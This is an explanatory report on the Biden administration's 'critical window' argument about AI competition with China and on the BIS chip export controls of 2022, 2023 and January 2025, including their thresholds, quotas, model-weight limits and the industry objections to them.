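# How the Biden administration framed a closing window in AI competition with China

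## What did Biden officials say about America's AI lead and how long it would last?

Between 2021 and January 2025, officials in President Joe Biden's administration argued that the United States led China in artificial intelligence (AI) but could lose its lead, and had only a short time to secure it. They acted on this argument mainly through export controls on computer chips, which they announced in October 2022, tightened in October 2023, and extended to most of the world in January 2025. In the administration's last days, an official named this short period the "critical window."

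The argument's chief spokesman was Jake Sullivan, who coordinated foreign and defence policy for the president as national security advisor throughout Biden's term. He had earlier advised then-Vice President Biden and run the State Department's policy planning staff, according to *A Conversation with National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), an event page from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A small group on his staff, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, supplied much of the technical reasoning, which both men have since explained at length.

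### Chips, compute and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its answers improve. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips. Much of today's AI research needs data and compute "on an enormous scale", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025), a primer for policymakers.

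Officials focused on compute because of a research result. In 2020 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Buchanan, who became a White House special advisor on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that this paper and the GPT-3 language model of the same year convinced him and others then heading into government that compute mattered. If performance depends on compute, whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over performance. Buchanan admits that he could not have proved this to anyone in 2021.

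Chips were also the one ingredient that Washington and its friends could withhold. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. Each step takes so much money and know-how that only a handful of companies can do it, and nearly all of them are in the United States or friendly countries. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra argues that China has engineers, electricity and capital and is short only of hardware. He gave that interview in September 2025, after leaving government to head national security policy at Anthropic.

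The legal tool was the export control, which requires a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Such controls generally aim to slow a rival's technological progress and limit its production in security-related industries, according to the economists Liu, Liu and colleagues. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran them jointly through a committee known as CoCom to keep cutting-edge military technology from the Soviet bloc, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

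### The end of the sliding scale

After the Cold War, the United States relaxed its policy to what Sullivan would later call a "sliding scale." It would stay a couple of technology generations ahead of its rivals and let companies sell them less advanced technology. In *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS*, Kilcrease describes the intent as trading freely for civilian purposes as long as U.S. officials were confident of a lead of one to two generations over China.

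There are two explanations for how this policy came about. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that CoCom never had a principle of offering the Soviets technology two generations old, and that the idea caught on only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America had no great rival planning to fight it. On that account, the return of a rival is reason enough to drop the policy. *Walk the Line*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a commercial reason. William Perry, later defence secretary, saw that the military had come to depend on private technology firms, which earned little of their revenue from military orders and needed exports to stay healthy. That reason still applied after China became a rival, and chip companies later pressed it hard.

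Sullivan's public statements began with a warning in July 2021, when he told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, that Americans had treated their technological advantages as "somehow permanent and invincible", according to the White House transcript. As evidence, he said the country had held more than 35 percent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity in 1990, that its share had since fallen by two-thirds, and that it could no longer make the most advanced chips. He said long-term leadership "is not assured", but he gave no date by which the United States might lose it. Most of his remedies were domestic, covering research money, talent and competition policy, and he mentioned export controls briefly.

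On September 16, 2022, Sullivan told a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology competition, that the United States had to revisit its old premise of keeping only "relative" advantages. According to the White House text, he said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer fitted the strategic environment and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

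Suppose chips double in performance with each generation and China can get advanced chips only by buying them. Under the old policy, a sliding scale of two generations, the limit rose as American chips improved, so America's best chip would always be four times as powerful as the best one on sale to China. If Washington freezes the limit instead, the ratio rises to eight after one more generation and sixteen after two, and it keeps growing for as long as China cannot make the chips itself.

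Sullivan was referring to "advanced logic and memory chips", which process and store data, rather than to AI models. In the speech, he listed AI as one of several computing technologies, and computing as one of three important families of technology, along with biotechnology and clean energy. He linked chips to AI later, in an interview with The Wire China, where he said that a large lead in compute would help the United States sustain a lead in AI, so it should not sell chips only one generation old. He gave no deadline more specific than "the coming decade", but his hosts' new report, according to the Boston Global Forum's (2022) summary, called for a better American position by 2025 and listed technologies on which the country had to act by 2030.

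The goal of a lead "as large as possible" also had limits in practice. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his own view was "always maximalist", but that someone in Sullivan's position had to weigh concerns that a specialist in AI and chips did not.

### A decisive decade and a small yard

The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) followed on October 12. It said that in the competition with China "the next ten years will be the decisive decade", and that choices made now would fix America's competitive position long into the future. The phrase covered far more than AI. The "window of opportunity" that the strategy said will "narrow drastically" concerns shared threats such as climate change, and a second "narrow window of opportunity" concerns preparation for the next pandemic. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), held the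 same day, Sullivan said the decade was critical both for setting the terms of competition, particularly with China, and for getting ahead of other challenges, "most notably the climate crisis". AI fell under competition, as one part of technology.

That afternoon Sullivan presented the strategy at Georgetown University and adopted the slogan that people most associate with him. "Small yard, high fence" means strict controls on a few technologies that matter for national security, with other trade left open. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, had urged this approach in 2019 testimony to Congress, which DigiChina, a Stanford project, published. She credited the phrase to Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the official text of the speech, Sullivan acknowledges that think tanks and universities had been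 citing the concept for years and adds, "We are now implementing it."

Sullivan's policy differed from "the original conception" of small yard, high fence, which according to Kilcrease was to stay one to two generations ahead. Sullivan had rejected that idea less than a month before. He kept the range of controlled goods narrow but made the restrictions stricter. When The Wire China told him that the two slogans sounded quite different, he answered that the yard was small because it held only high-end technologies with security applications, and the fence was high because the restrictions on those were strict. The slogans are compatible, since the yard describes which goods Washington controls and the "large lead" describes how far behind it wants China to be in those goods. He added that leaving most trade alone also had a diplomatic purpose, because it could show Beijing that Washington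 was holding back and so discourage a sharp retaliation.

Officials' stated reasons for the controls shifted over time. At Georgetown, Sullivan said that the restricted chips and tools went into weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. He did not mention large language models in that passage, and ChatGPT was still some weeks from release. In January 2025 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the chip controls "have all been about impeding" China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025). Chhabra's account to ChinaTalk largely reconciles the two. He said language models were already "a big focus" in 2022, but weapons design was the easiest use for people to understand. He conceded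 that weapons design does not take chips on a scale that the controls would really affect. The public case in 2022 was therefore accurate but left out a good part of the motive.

Sullivan brought the slogan to a wider audience in April 2023, in a speech on the administration's economic policy at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023). Some listeners thought it too mild. Oren Cass, of the conservative group American Compass, wrote in reactions collected by Brookings that the United States needed to decouple from China altogether. When Sullivan returned on October 23, 2024, his host said people had both applauded and criticised "the now famous phrase" (Brookings, 2024).

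On that second visit Sullivan explained how the administration decided what went inside the yard. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to US national security?
- In which of them does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
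- How far do competitors have immediate substitutes, whether homemade or from third countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build and keep around a given control?

Advanced AI chips did well on all four questions in 2022. The answer to the third can change over time, because a control on chips becomes less effective once China can make comparable ones. Sullivan did not say how long he expected that to take. He said that "the yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly", but critics disputed this, and within weeks a CNAS (2024) commentary described the strategy's contradictions as piling up.

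### "Our lead is not guaranteed"

The next day, Sullivan spoke at the National Defense University in Washington to launch Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which gave instructions to the defence and intelligence agencies. The speech was his fullest public discussion of the lead. He said America was building "a meaningful AI advantage", but added, "Our lead is not guaranteed. It is not pre-ordained."

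He dwelt on the danger of slow adoption. The United States could have the best models and still fall behind if a competitor put AI to military use faster. He compared this to owning the best team and losing "because we didn't put it on the field". He also praised the limits on rivals' access to chips, and mentioned theft of American technology and the shrinking federal research budget. His only warning with a rough time frame was that the country would risk falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power "in the next few years".

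Sullivan also acknowledged how little anyone knew about what would come next. Over four years he had asked scientists, company heads and civil society groups what to expect. Some experts thought AI would keep improving exponentially and might bring one of the largest technological shifts in history "well within this decade". Others, at the opposite end of the range, thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most for the foreseeable future. Sullivan endorsed neither view. He called the uncertainty unprecedented and said policy had to be ready for every scenario in that range, in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

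### The critical window of January 2025

Less than three months later, the administration's tone had changed. On January 12, 2025, eight days before Donald Trump took office, officials briefed reporters on a call about the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide conditions for exporting AI chips and some model weights. The best-known statement about the window comes from that call, but news outlets disagreed about who made it.

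Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) has the longest quotation, from an unnamed senior White House official: "We're in a critical window right now, particularly vis-à-vis China." The official said estimates of how far American models were ahead ranged from six to 18 months, "and so every minute counts from our perspective". Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) also attributes the estimate and "every minute counts" to a senior administration official. Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* names Sullivan as the speaker, quotes him on a "critical time window" and paraphrases the estimate of six to 18 months. It is safest to attribute the remarks to "a senior official", because two of the three outlets withhold the name and Defense One named Sullivan as the source of a different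 remark on the same day.

The official gave a range of other people's estimates and did not say whose they were. The range describes the model lead, which is how many months American models are ahead of Chinese ones. Chip controls act directly on a separate quantity, the compute lead, which is how many times more compute the United States has than China. A country can have several times more compute and still be only months ahead in models.

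The official also had a practical reason for hurry. If the incoming administration froze the controls, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up remote computing facilities in third countries, Axios reported. On this view, a gap in enforcement would do lasting damage because China would keep the chips it had already bought.

The remarks attributed to Sullivan by name from those days are less specific about time. Defense One reports that he told reporters on Sunday that many leading developers were projecting that AI would exceed human capabilities in fields from physics to electrical engineering "in the very near future". He relayed this projection without endorsing it. On Monday he said the stakes were "just profound" if China rather than the United States determined AI's future, according to PBS News' *White House holds news briefing as officials say Israel-Hamas ceasefire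 deal near*. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's official release, he spoke of a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership". Biden was plainer in his last foreign policy speech on Monday afternoon. Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI* quotes him as saying "we are in the lead, and must stay in the lead".

With three days left in office, Sullivan gave Axios a telephone interview. The resulting *Behind the Curtain* column opens with the statement that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America prevails. That statement is the reporters' summary of his warning, and none of his quoted words in the column mentions a number of years. The column quotes him as saying that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", that government and AI companies will need a new kind of relationship, and that "I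 personally am not an AI doomer". It also says he urged Trump to seek a global AI framework with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The reporters paraphrase unnamed senior Biden officials as telling them in background conversations that every move was meant to keep China from winning.

### Two estimates of time

None of these statements explains why the window should be a matter of years. Chhabra, the National Security Council's former coordinator for technology, came closest in his ChinaTalk interview, where he based his reasoning on two estimates.

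Chhabra thought there was "next to no likelihood" of preventing China from eventually making advanced chips at scale. In one industry after another, he said, China had bought a technology until it could make it, then pushed out the American supplier, then pursued the world market. He also denied that Biden's controls had set off the drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing had already learned that dependence was risky from American action against the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei under the first Trump administration. He therefore thought controls could preserve an advantage only temporarily, and he expected hardware to remain America's advantage "for the next several years".

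The other estimate is how soon AI will become transformative, meaning that it changes military and economic power on a large scale. He offered "the next three years" and suggested discounting that, but said that even a 60 or 70 percent chance would have large implications for strategy.

The value of the lead depends on whether transformative AI arrives before Chinese chips do. If it does, China will be short of compute when compute matters most, and even a temporary lead could have lasting effects. If not, the United States will have given up sales and strained relations for an advantage that disappears before it matters much. The argument therefore requires estimates for both events, but Chhabra put odds on only one. "Several years" and "three years" are close enough that a modest error in either could reverse the order. He was also speaking in 2025 for a company that sells frontier models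 and campaigns for export controls, so the interview is better evidence of the reasoning behind the argument than of what officials believed in 2022.

He did put odds on the estimate that Sullivan had declined to make in October 2024. Experts at the fast end of Sullivan's spectrum think the window is real and short. If progress levels off, a lead of six to 18 months matters less, because the follower soon reaches roughly the same plateau and the advantage goes to whoever applies the technology better. Buchanan answered in his own ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025, that the case for the chip controls never depended on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He said the controls were justified because the same chips served nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. This is a fair defence of having some controls, but a weaker defence of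 "as large of a lead as possible", since Chhabra conceded that weapons work takes relatively few chips.

Buchanan said that even a large compute lead only "buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He compared the situation to that of the tank, which the British and French developed in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun Europe at the start of the Second.

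## How did the export rules of 2022, 2023 and January 2025 work?

Before October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips mostly by putting companies and laboratories it distrusted on the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exporters needed a licence to supply anyone on the list. Other controls applied only if an American knew that their work would serve a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, explains that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had weakened such controls by making it hard to tell what an item was for.

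BIS therefore switched from restricting particular buyers to restricting products. Anyone selling a chip above a certain performance level to anyone in China would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The stated purpose was military. According to the rule, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. BIS mentioned AI several times in this passage and cited China's plan to lead the world in it by 2030, but treated AI mainly as a means to those ends.

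### October 2022: the chip limit

A chip needed a licence if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing power of at least 4,800. BIS calculated processing power by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers processed. This makes different chips comparable, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

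Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit of 4,800, and its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had evidently set the limit just below the A100. The H100, which Nvidia was then bringing to market, does about 989 trillion and scores 15,824. The limit is a fixed number, as Sullivan had implied three weeks earlier when he rejected the sliding scale.

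TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so limiting only shipments from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore also claimed authority over foreign-made chips if the seller knew they were going to China and if either the chips or the major equipment in the factory that made them were produced from certain American technology or software. The rule covers practically every advanced chip factory in the world. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the surveillance company Dahua, BIS claimed authority over a wider range of foreign goods.

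To keep buyers from assembling a powerful machine from weaker parts, the rule also required a licence for many chips below the limit if the seller knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a cube 35 feet on each side.

### October 2022: the limits on making chips

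The other half of the rule concerned China's own chip factories. BIS listed certain advanced chipmaking machines that needed a licence for China. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knew it would help make advanced chips at a Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the accompanying press release, gives a threshold for each type of chip:

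- Logic chips, which do the computing: three-dimensional transistors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory: a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less.
- NAND flash, which stores data: 128 layers or more.

BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, but would decide case by case on licences for factories that foreign multinationals ran in China. This spared some companies from allied countries with large plants there from the stricter rule.

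The rules also limited what "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, could do. Without these limits, a Chinese factory could have bought a machine that contained nothing under US jurisdiction and hired Americans to keep it running. US persons now needed a licence to ship, help ship or service even a wholly foreign item if it would help China make chips above the thresholds. The restriction no longer depended on their knowing that the chips would end up in a weapon.

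Chhabra expected China to make advanced chips sooner or later. If so, the rule's controls on tools and expertise matter more for the critical window than its chip limit, because they affect how long the American advantage lasts. The chip limit affects only how large that advantage is in the meantime.

BIS brought the machine controls into force on October 7, the day it released the rule. The limits on US persons took effect on October 12 and the chip limit on October 21. BIS did not ask for comments beforehand on the machine controls, citing "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". To avoid disrupting supply chains, it let foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China until April 2023 if the chips were for customers outside China. It expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all of them for chips and the computers containing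 them.

### October 2023: closing the slow-link gap

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions of the chip limit, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reducing either one. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut its link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 still scored 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia did the same with the H100 and called the result the H800, so Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that scored more than three times the limit.

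BIS had some reason to include the link, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves chips idle until those results arrive. But a link a third slower does not make a chip a third less useful, and engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17, dropped the link condition. BIS renamed the old calculation total processing performance (TPP) and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A800 and H800 both exceeded this threshold. The official purpose had not changed. The subtitle of BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) still refers to concerns "Posed by PRC Military Modernization".

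Buyers could also get around a limit on processing power per chip by buying more, smaller chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 changes as a response to that workaround. BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the strictest controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

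If a designer cuts an A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer can recover the original computing power by purchasing all three. But each chip has the same density as the A100, 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, which is above 5.92, so each needs a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the designer has to make the chip less dense, which takes more silicon for the same computing power and so costs more.

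Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The chip is about as large as the H100, so its density is only about 2.9. BIS had also set lower limits for weaker data-centre chips, but for chips of that density they started at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 fell just under that too. Its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. But TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters greatly when a finished model is answering users, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the standard H100. The 2023 limits therefore restricted China's ability to train models more than its ability to run them.

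In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. This stacked memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and Chinese chip designers needed to get it from abroad.

In the 2023 rule, BIS also required licences for exports to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, from which chips might be sent on to China. The rule covered the overseas branches of Chinese companies, so that a Chinese cloud provider could not avoid the restrictions by building its data centre in a neighbouring country. BIS loosened its treatment of some gaming chips, which can be very powerful but are not meant for data centres. Companies would have to notify the government of certain sales, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*.

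### January 2025: quotas for most of the world

After 2023, the main gaps in the rules were in third countries. Smugglers could bring chips from those countries into China, or Chinese companies could rent chips there and use them remotely. Sullivan said the AI Diffusion Rule would make it "hard for our strategic competitors to use smuggling and remote access", according to a report carried by SpaceDaily.

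The official purpose had also grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's preamble, warns that advanced models could help people without expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, and says BIS is regulating how such models and "large clusters" of chips spread worldwide. In 2022 BIS had mainly described AI as something that armies and police forces use, but now it treated the model itself as a dangerous good. The White House fact sheet adds a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

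BIS required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, and then made exceptions according to three groups of countries, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out:

- **Close allies:** the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips there without a licence, once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them.
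- **Embargoed countries:** Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- **Middle countries:** everyone else, from India, Israel and Saudi Arabia to Poland and Switzerland. Buyers there faced quotas.

A company's home country counted as well as the chips' location. BIS would treat a Chinese company's data centre in Germany as Chinese.

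The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets the quotas in TPP. The table below converts them into H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One middle country, under licence | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion for 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 |
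| A "national validated end user", in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

The country cap is 790,000,000 units of computing power, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,824 units each. The quotas for national validated end users are all exact multiples of 15,825, so officials apparently started with round numbers of H100s and converted them. Because the cap limits computing power, it would cover only about 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100.

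The rule exempted up to 1,700 chips per customer per calendar year, counted across all sellers, and it treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one customer. Without these limits, a smuggler could have placed the same order many times under different names. The rule is stricter than the fact sheet, which describes the exemption as applying to "orders". Exempt purchases did not count towards the country cap.

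A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which BIS began to control model weights, would take roughly five years on 1,700 H100s and two months on 50,000, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed. The 1,700-chip exemption was far too small for training a frontier model, but a country that put its whole 50,000-chip quota into one data centre could in principle have trained one by the standards of early 2025. The cap would prevent this only as training runs grew.

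### Validated end users and model weights

Companies that wanted more chips could become validated end users, which required them to follow security rules and report regularly. BIS required the security controls that US agencies demand for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and it prohibited windows in the core server areas.

"Universal" status was for companies from the United States and the close allies. It set no fixed quota, but a company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power in middle countries and at most 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could install up to 70,000 in India but would need at least 500,000 in the United States. Once it reached its limit in India, it could add seven chips there only if it added 93 elsewhere, so expanding abroad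 would also have led to more construction at home.

Companies from middle countries could also apply for "National" status, which covered one country at a time and carried the 320,000-chip limit. Applicants had to show how they could prove that chips had not been moved. The rule suggests, as one method, timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a chip that has moved to another country will take longer to reply.

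BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Someone who can steal a finished model doesn't need to smuggle chips to train one, so companies needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, so no existing model was affected. Companies from the United States and close allies could still store such weights in secure facilities outside the embargoed countries.

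Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. BIS also let the threshold for closed models rise with the best open model, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one already available online. An open model from any country, including China, could therefore raise the threshold.

The rule's limits on remote access were narrower than Sullivan's remark suggests. Validated end users could not let a company from outside the United States and its close allies rent their chips to train a controlled model. BIS told other cloud providers to treat such requests as a warning sign and to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. But it explicitly allowed validated end users to rent out chips for running models, and the limits on training did not cover smaller models. A Chinese company could therefore still do a good deal of useful work on American chips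 abroad.

### How officials built time into the rule

The country cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this a "three-year roadmap" in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* and declined to set quotas for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. Officials had roughly the same three years in mind when they spoke of a critical window. But BIS did not say that the window would close in 2027, and three years is also a convenient planning period for companies building data centres.

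The quotas for national validated end users rose by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s each quarter in 2025 and 50,000 each quarter in 2026. The stated aim was to limit the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters "at any given time". The rising quotas look much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected for China. Trusted companies in middle countries would get steadily more computing power on a timetable set by Washington, while the limit for China stayed at 4,800 TPP.

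Location mattered as much as quantity. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". If the next few years were decisive, the largest data centres had to be built there from the start, because data centres are hard to move. The proportions for universal validated end users and the ban on their training controlled models in middle countries both served this purpose.

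The compliance timetable fits less well with "every minute counts". BIS made the rule effective on January 13, 2025, but gave companies 120 days, until May 15, to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements. It said companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. The older controls on China stayed in force during those months, so the delay mattered mostly in the middle countries. But the senior official who warned against freezing the rule expected China to set up remote computing in those countries. Chips that arrived there before 2025 also did not count towards the quotas.

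The delay also left the next administration to decide whether to keep the rule. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters she expected the next administration might make changes after hearing from industry. The Trump administration abandoned the rule just before companies had to comply.

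## What did chip and cloud companies object to, and were they right?

Chip and cloud companies began attacking the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. Ken Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, had evidently seen a draft. On January 5, 2025, eight days before the announcement, he predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would be one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the US technology industry. Most of the complaints that followed concerned only this rule. But one of them, that controls push China to make its own chips, applies equally to the 2022 and 2023 rules, and by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on whether it was right.

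### Ordinary hardware

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, objected that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware", Fox Business reported. Glueck made a similar point about cloud services, where banks and hospitals run everyday AI features on the same kind of processors that developers use to train frontier models. He wanted BIS to regulate only the largest data centres, which draw too much power to be hidden.

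The administration's answer was the exemption for customers buying up to about 1,700 chips a year. Officials said it covered the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The exemption deals with most of Finkle's examples, since few hospitals or game studios buy 1,700 H100s in a year, but it doesn't deal with Glueck's, because BIS counted a cloud company as a single buyer even though it buys chips on behalf of thousands of customers.

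In April the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn nearly all US chip revenue, sent BIS more detailed criticism, and much of it holds up. Some members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years, and another such increase would shrink the 1,700-chip exemption to about 425. Every middle country also got the same cap, so India could import one H100 for every 29,000 people and Luxembourg one for every 14. Unfinished chips that crossed several borders for packaging and testing could count against the caps more than once. The association also complained that BIS had left more than twenty NATO allies among the middle countries, but there were 19.

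### A final rule without a proposed one

The week before the announcement, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to publish only a proposed rule. A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency has read the comments and issued a final version. BIS instead issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. In December, another trade group, CCIA (2025), had joined four others in signing a letter about the rule's contents and its "rushed nature".

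In response, Sullivan said agencies had met several times over eight months and considered companies' views each time, and Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and Congress, Export Compliance Daily reported. This doesn't really contradict the complaint, because officials can listen to companies for eight months without inviting formal comments on a draft. A comment period is supposed to catch problems like the repeated counting of unfinished chips.

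The administration feared that buyers would stockpile chips, and a senior official defended the hurry by citing Huawei, which had bought years' worth of chips for its telecom base stations before strict US controls took hold. But the 120 days that BIS allowed for compliance also gave buyers in many middle-tier countries time to stockpile. The approaching inauguration was probably a bigger reason for the hurry.

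### Friendly countries and lost time

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that countries forced to choose between America and China might choose China, because "only one country is threatening to cut them off". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the same case. His *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector. Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland, and said customers in middle-tier countries were worried about getting enough chips.

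Industry made its own critical-window argument. Jason Oxman, ITI's president, warned that if the United States lost its advantage in the global AI ecosystem, it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain". Officials feared that China would keep whatever chips it bought during a delay, while Oxman feared that American companies would never win back the customers they lost. Both thought a mistake now would be hard to reverse, but they came to opposite conclusions about selling chips abroad because officials measured the lead in compute and Oxman measured it in market share.

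Oracle was still using the argument in June 2026, against a bill in Congress to restrict remote access. Glueck (2026) wrote in *How we win*, "There will be no second bite at this apple." He and Smith both used 5G as their precedent, where Huawei's cheap equipment spread so widely that replacing it became very expensive.

The precedent is a poor fit because Huawei had plenty of telecoms equipment to sell but has few AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026, even assuming twice the highest public estimate of its 2025 output. Chinese companies alone wanted more than that, so a middle-tier country that reached its quota could hardly have bought the difference from Huawei. BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody knows what customers would have done, but in August 2026 *Fighting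 Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

Market share in chips has also proved a poor guarantee of market share in AI. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform from which to spread. Customers can change models much more easily than a phone company can replace its masts, so they might not choose American AI even if American chips were used everywhere.

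### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had already rejected the idea in January 2025, saying that China's drive "has nothing to do with export controls" and that controls only made it harder, The National reported.

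Tarun Chhabra, who expected China to make its own chips with or without controls, also doubted that dependence would last. He challenged ChinaTalk's host to name a sector where keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked. The host pointed out that Anthropic was already training models on Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's, and Chhabra agreed that a determined government could probably make a similar switch.

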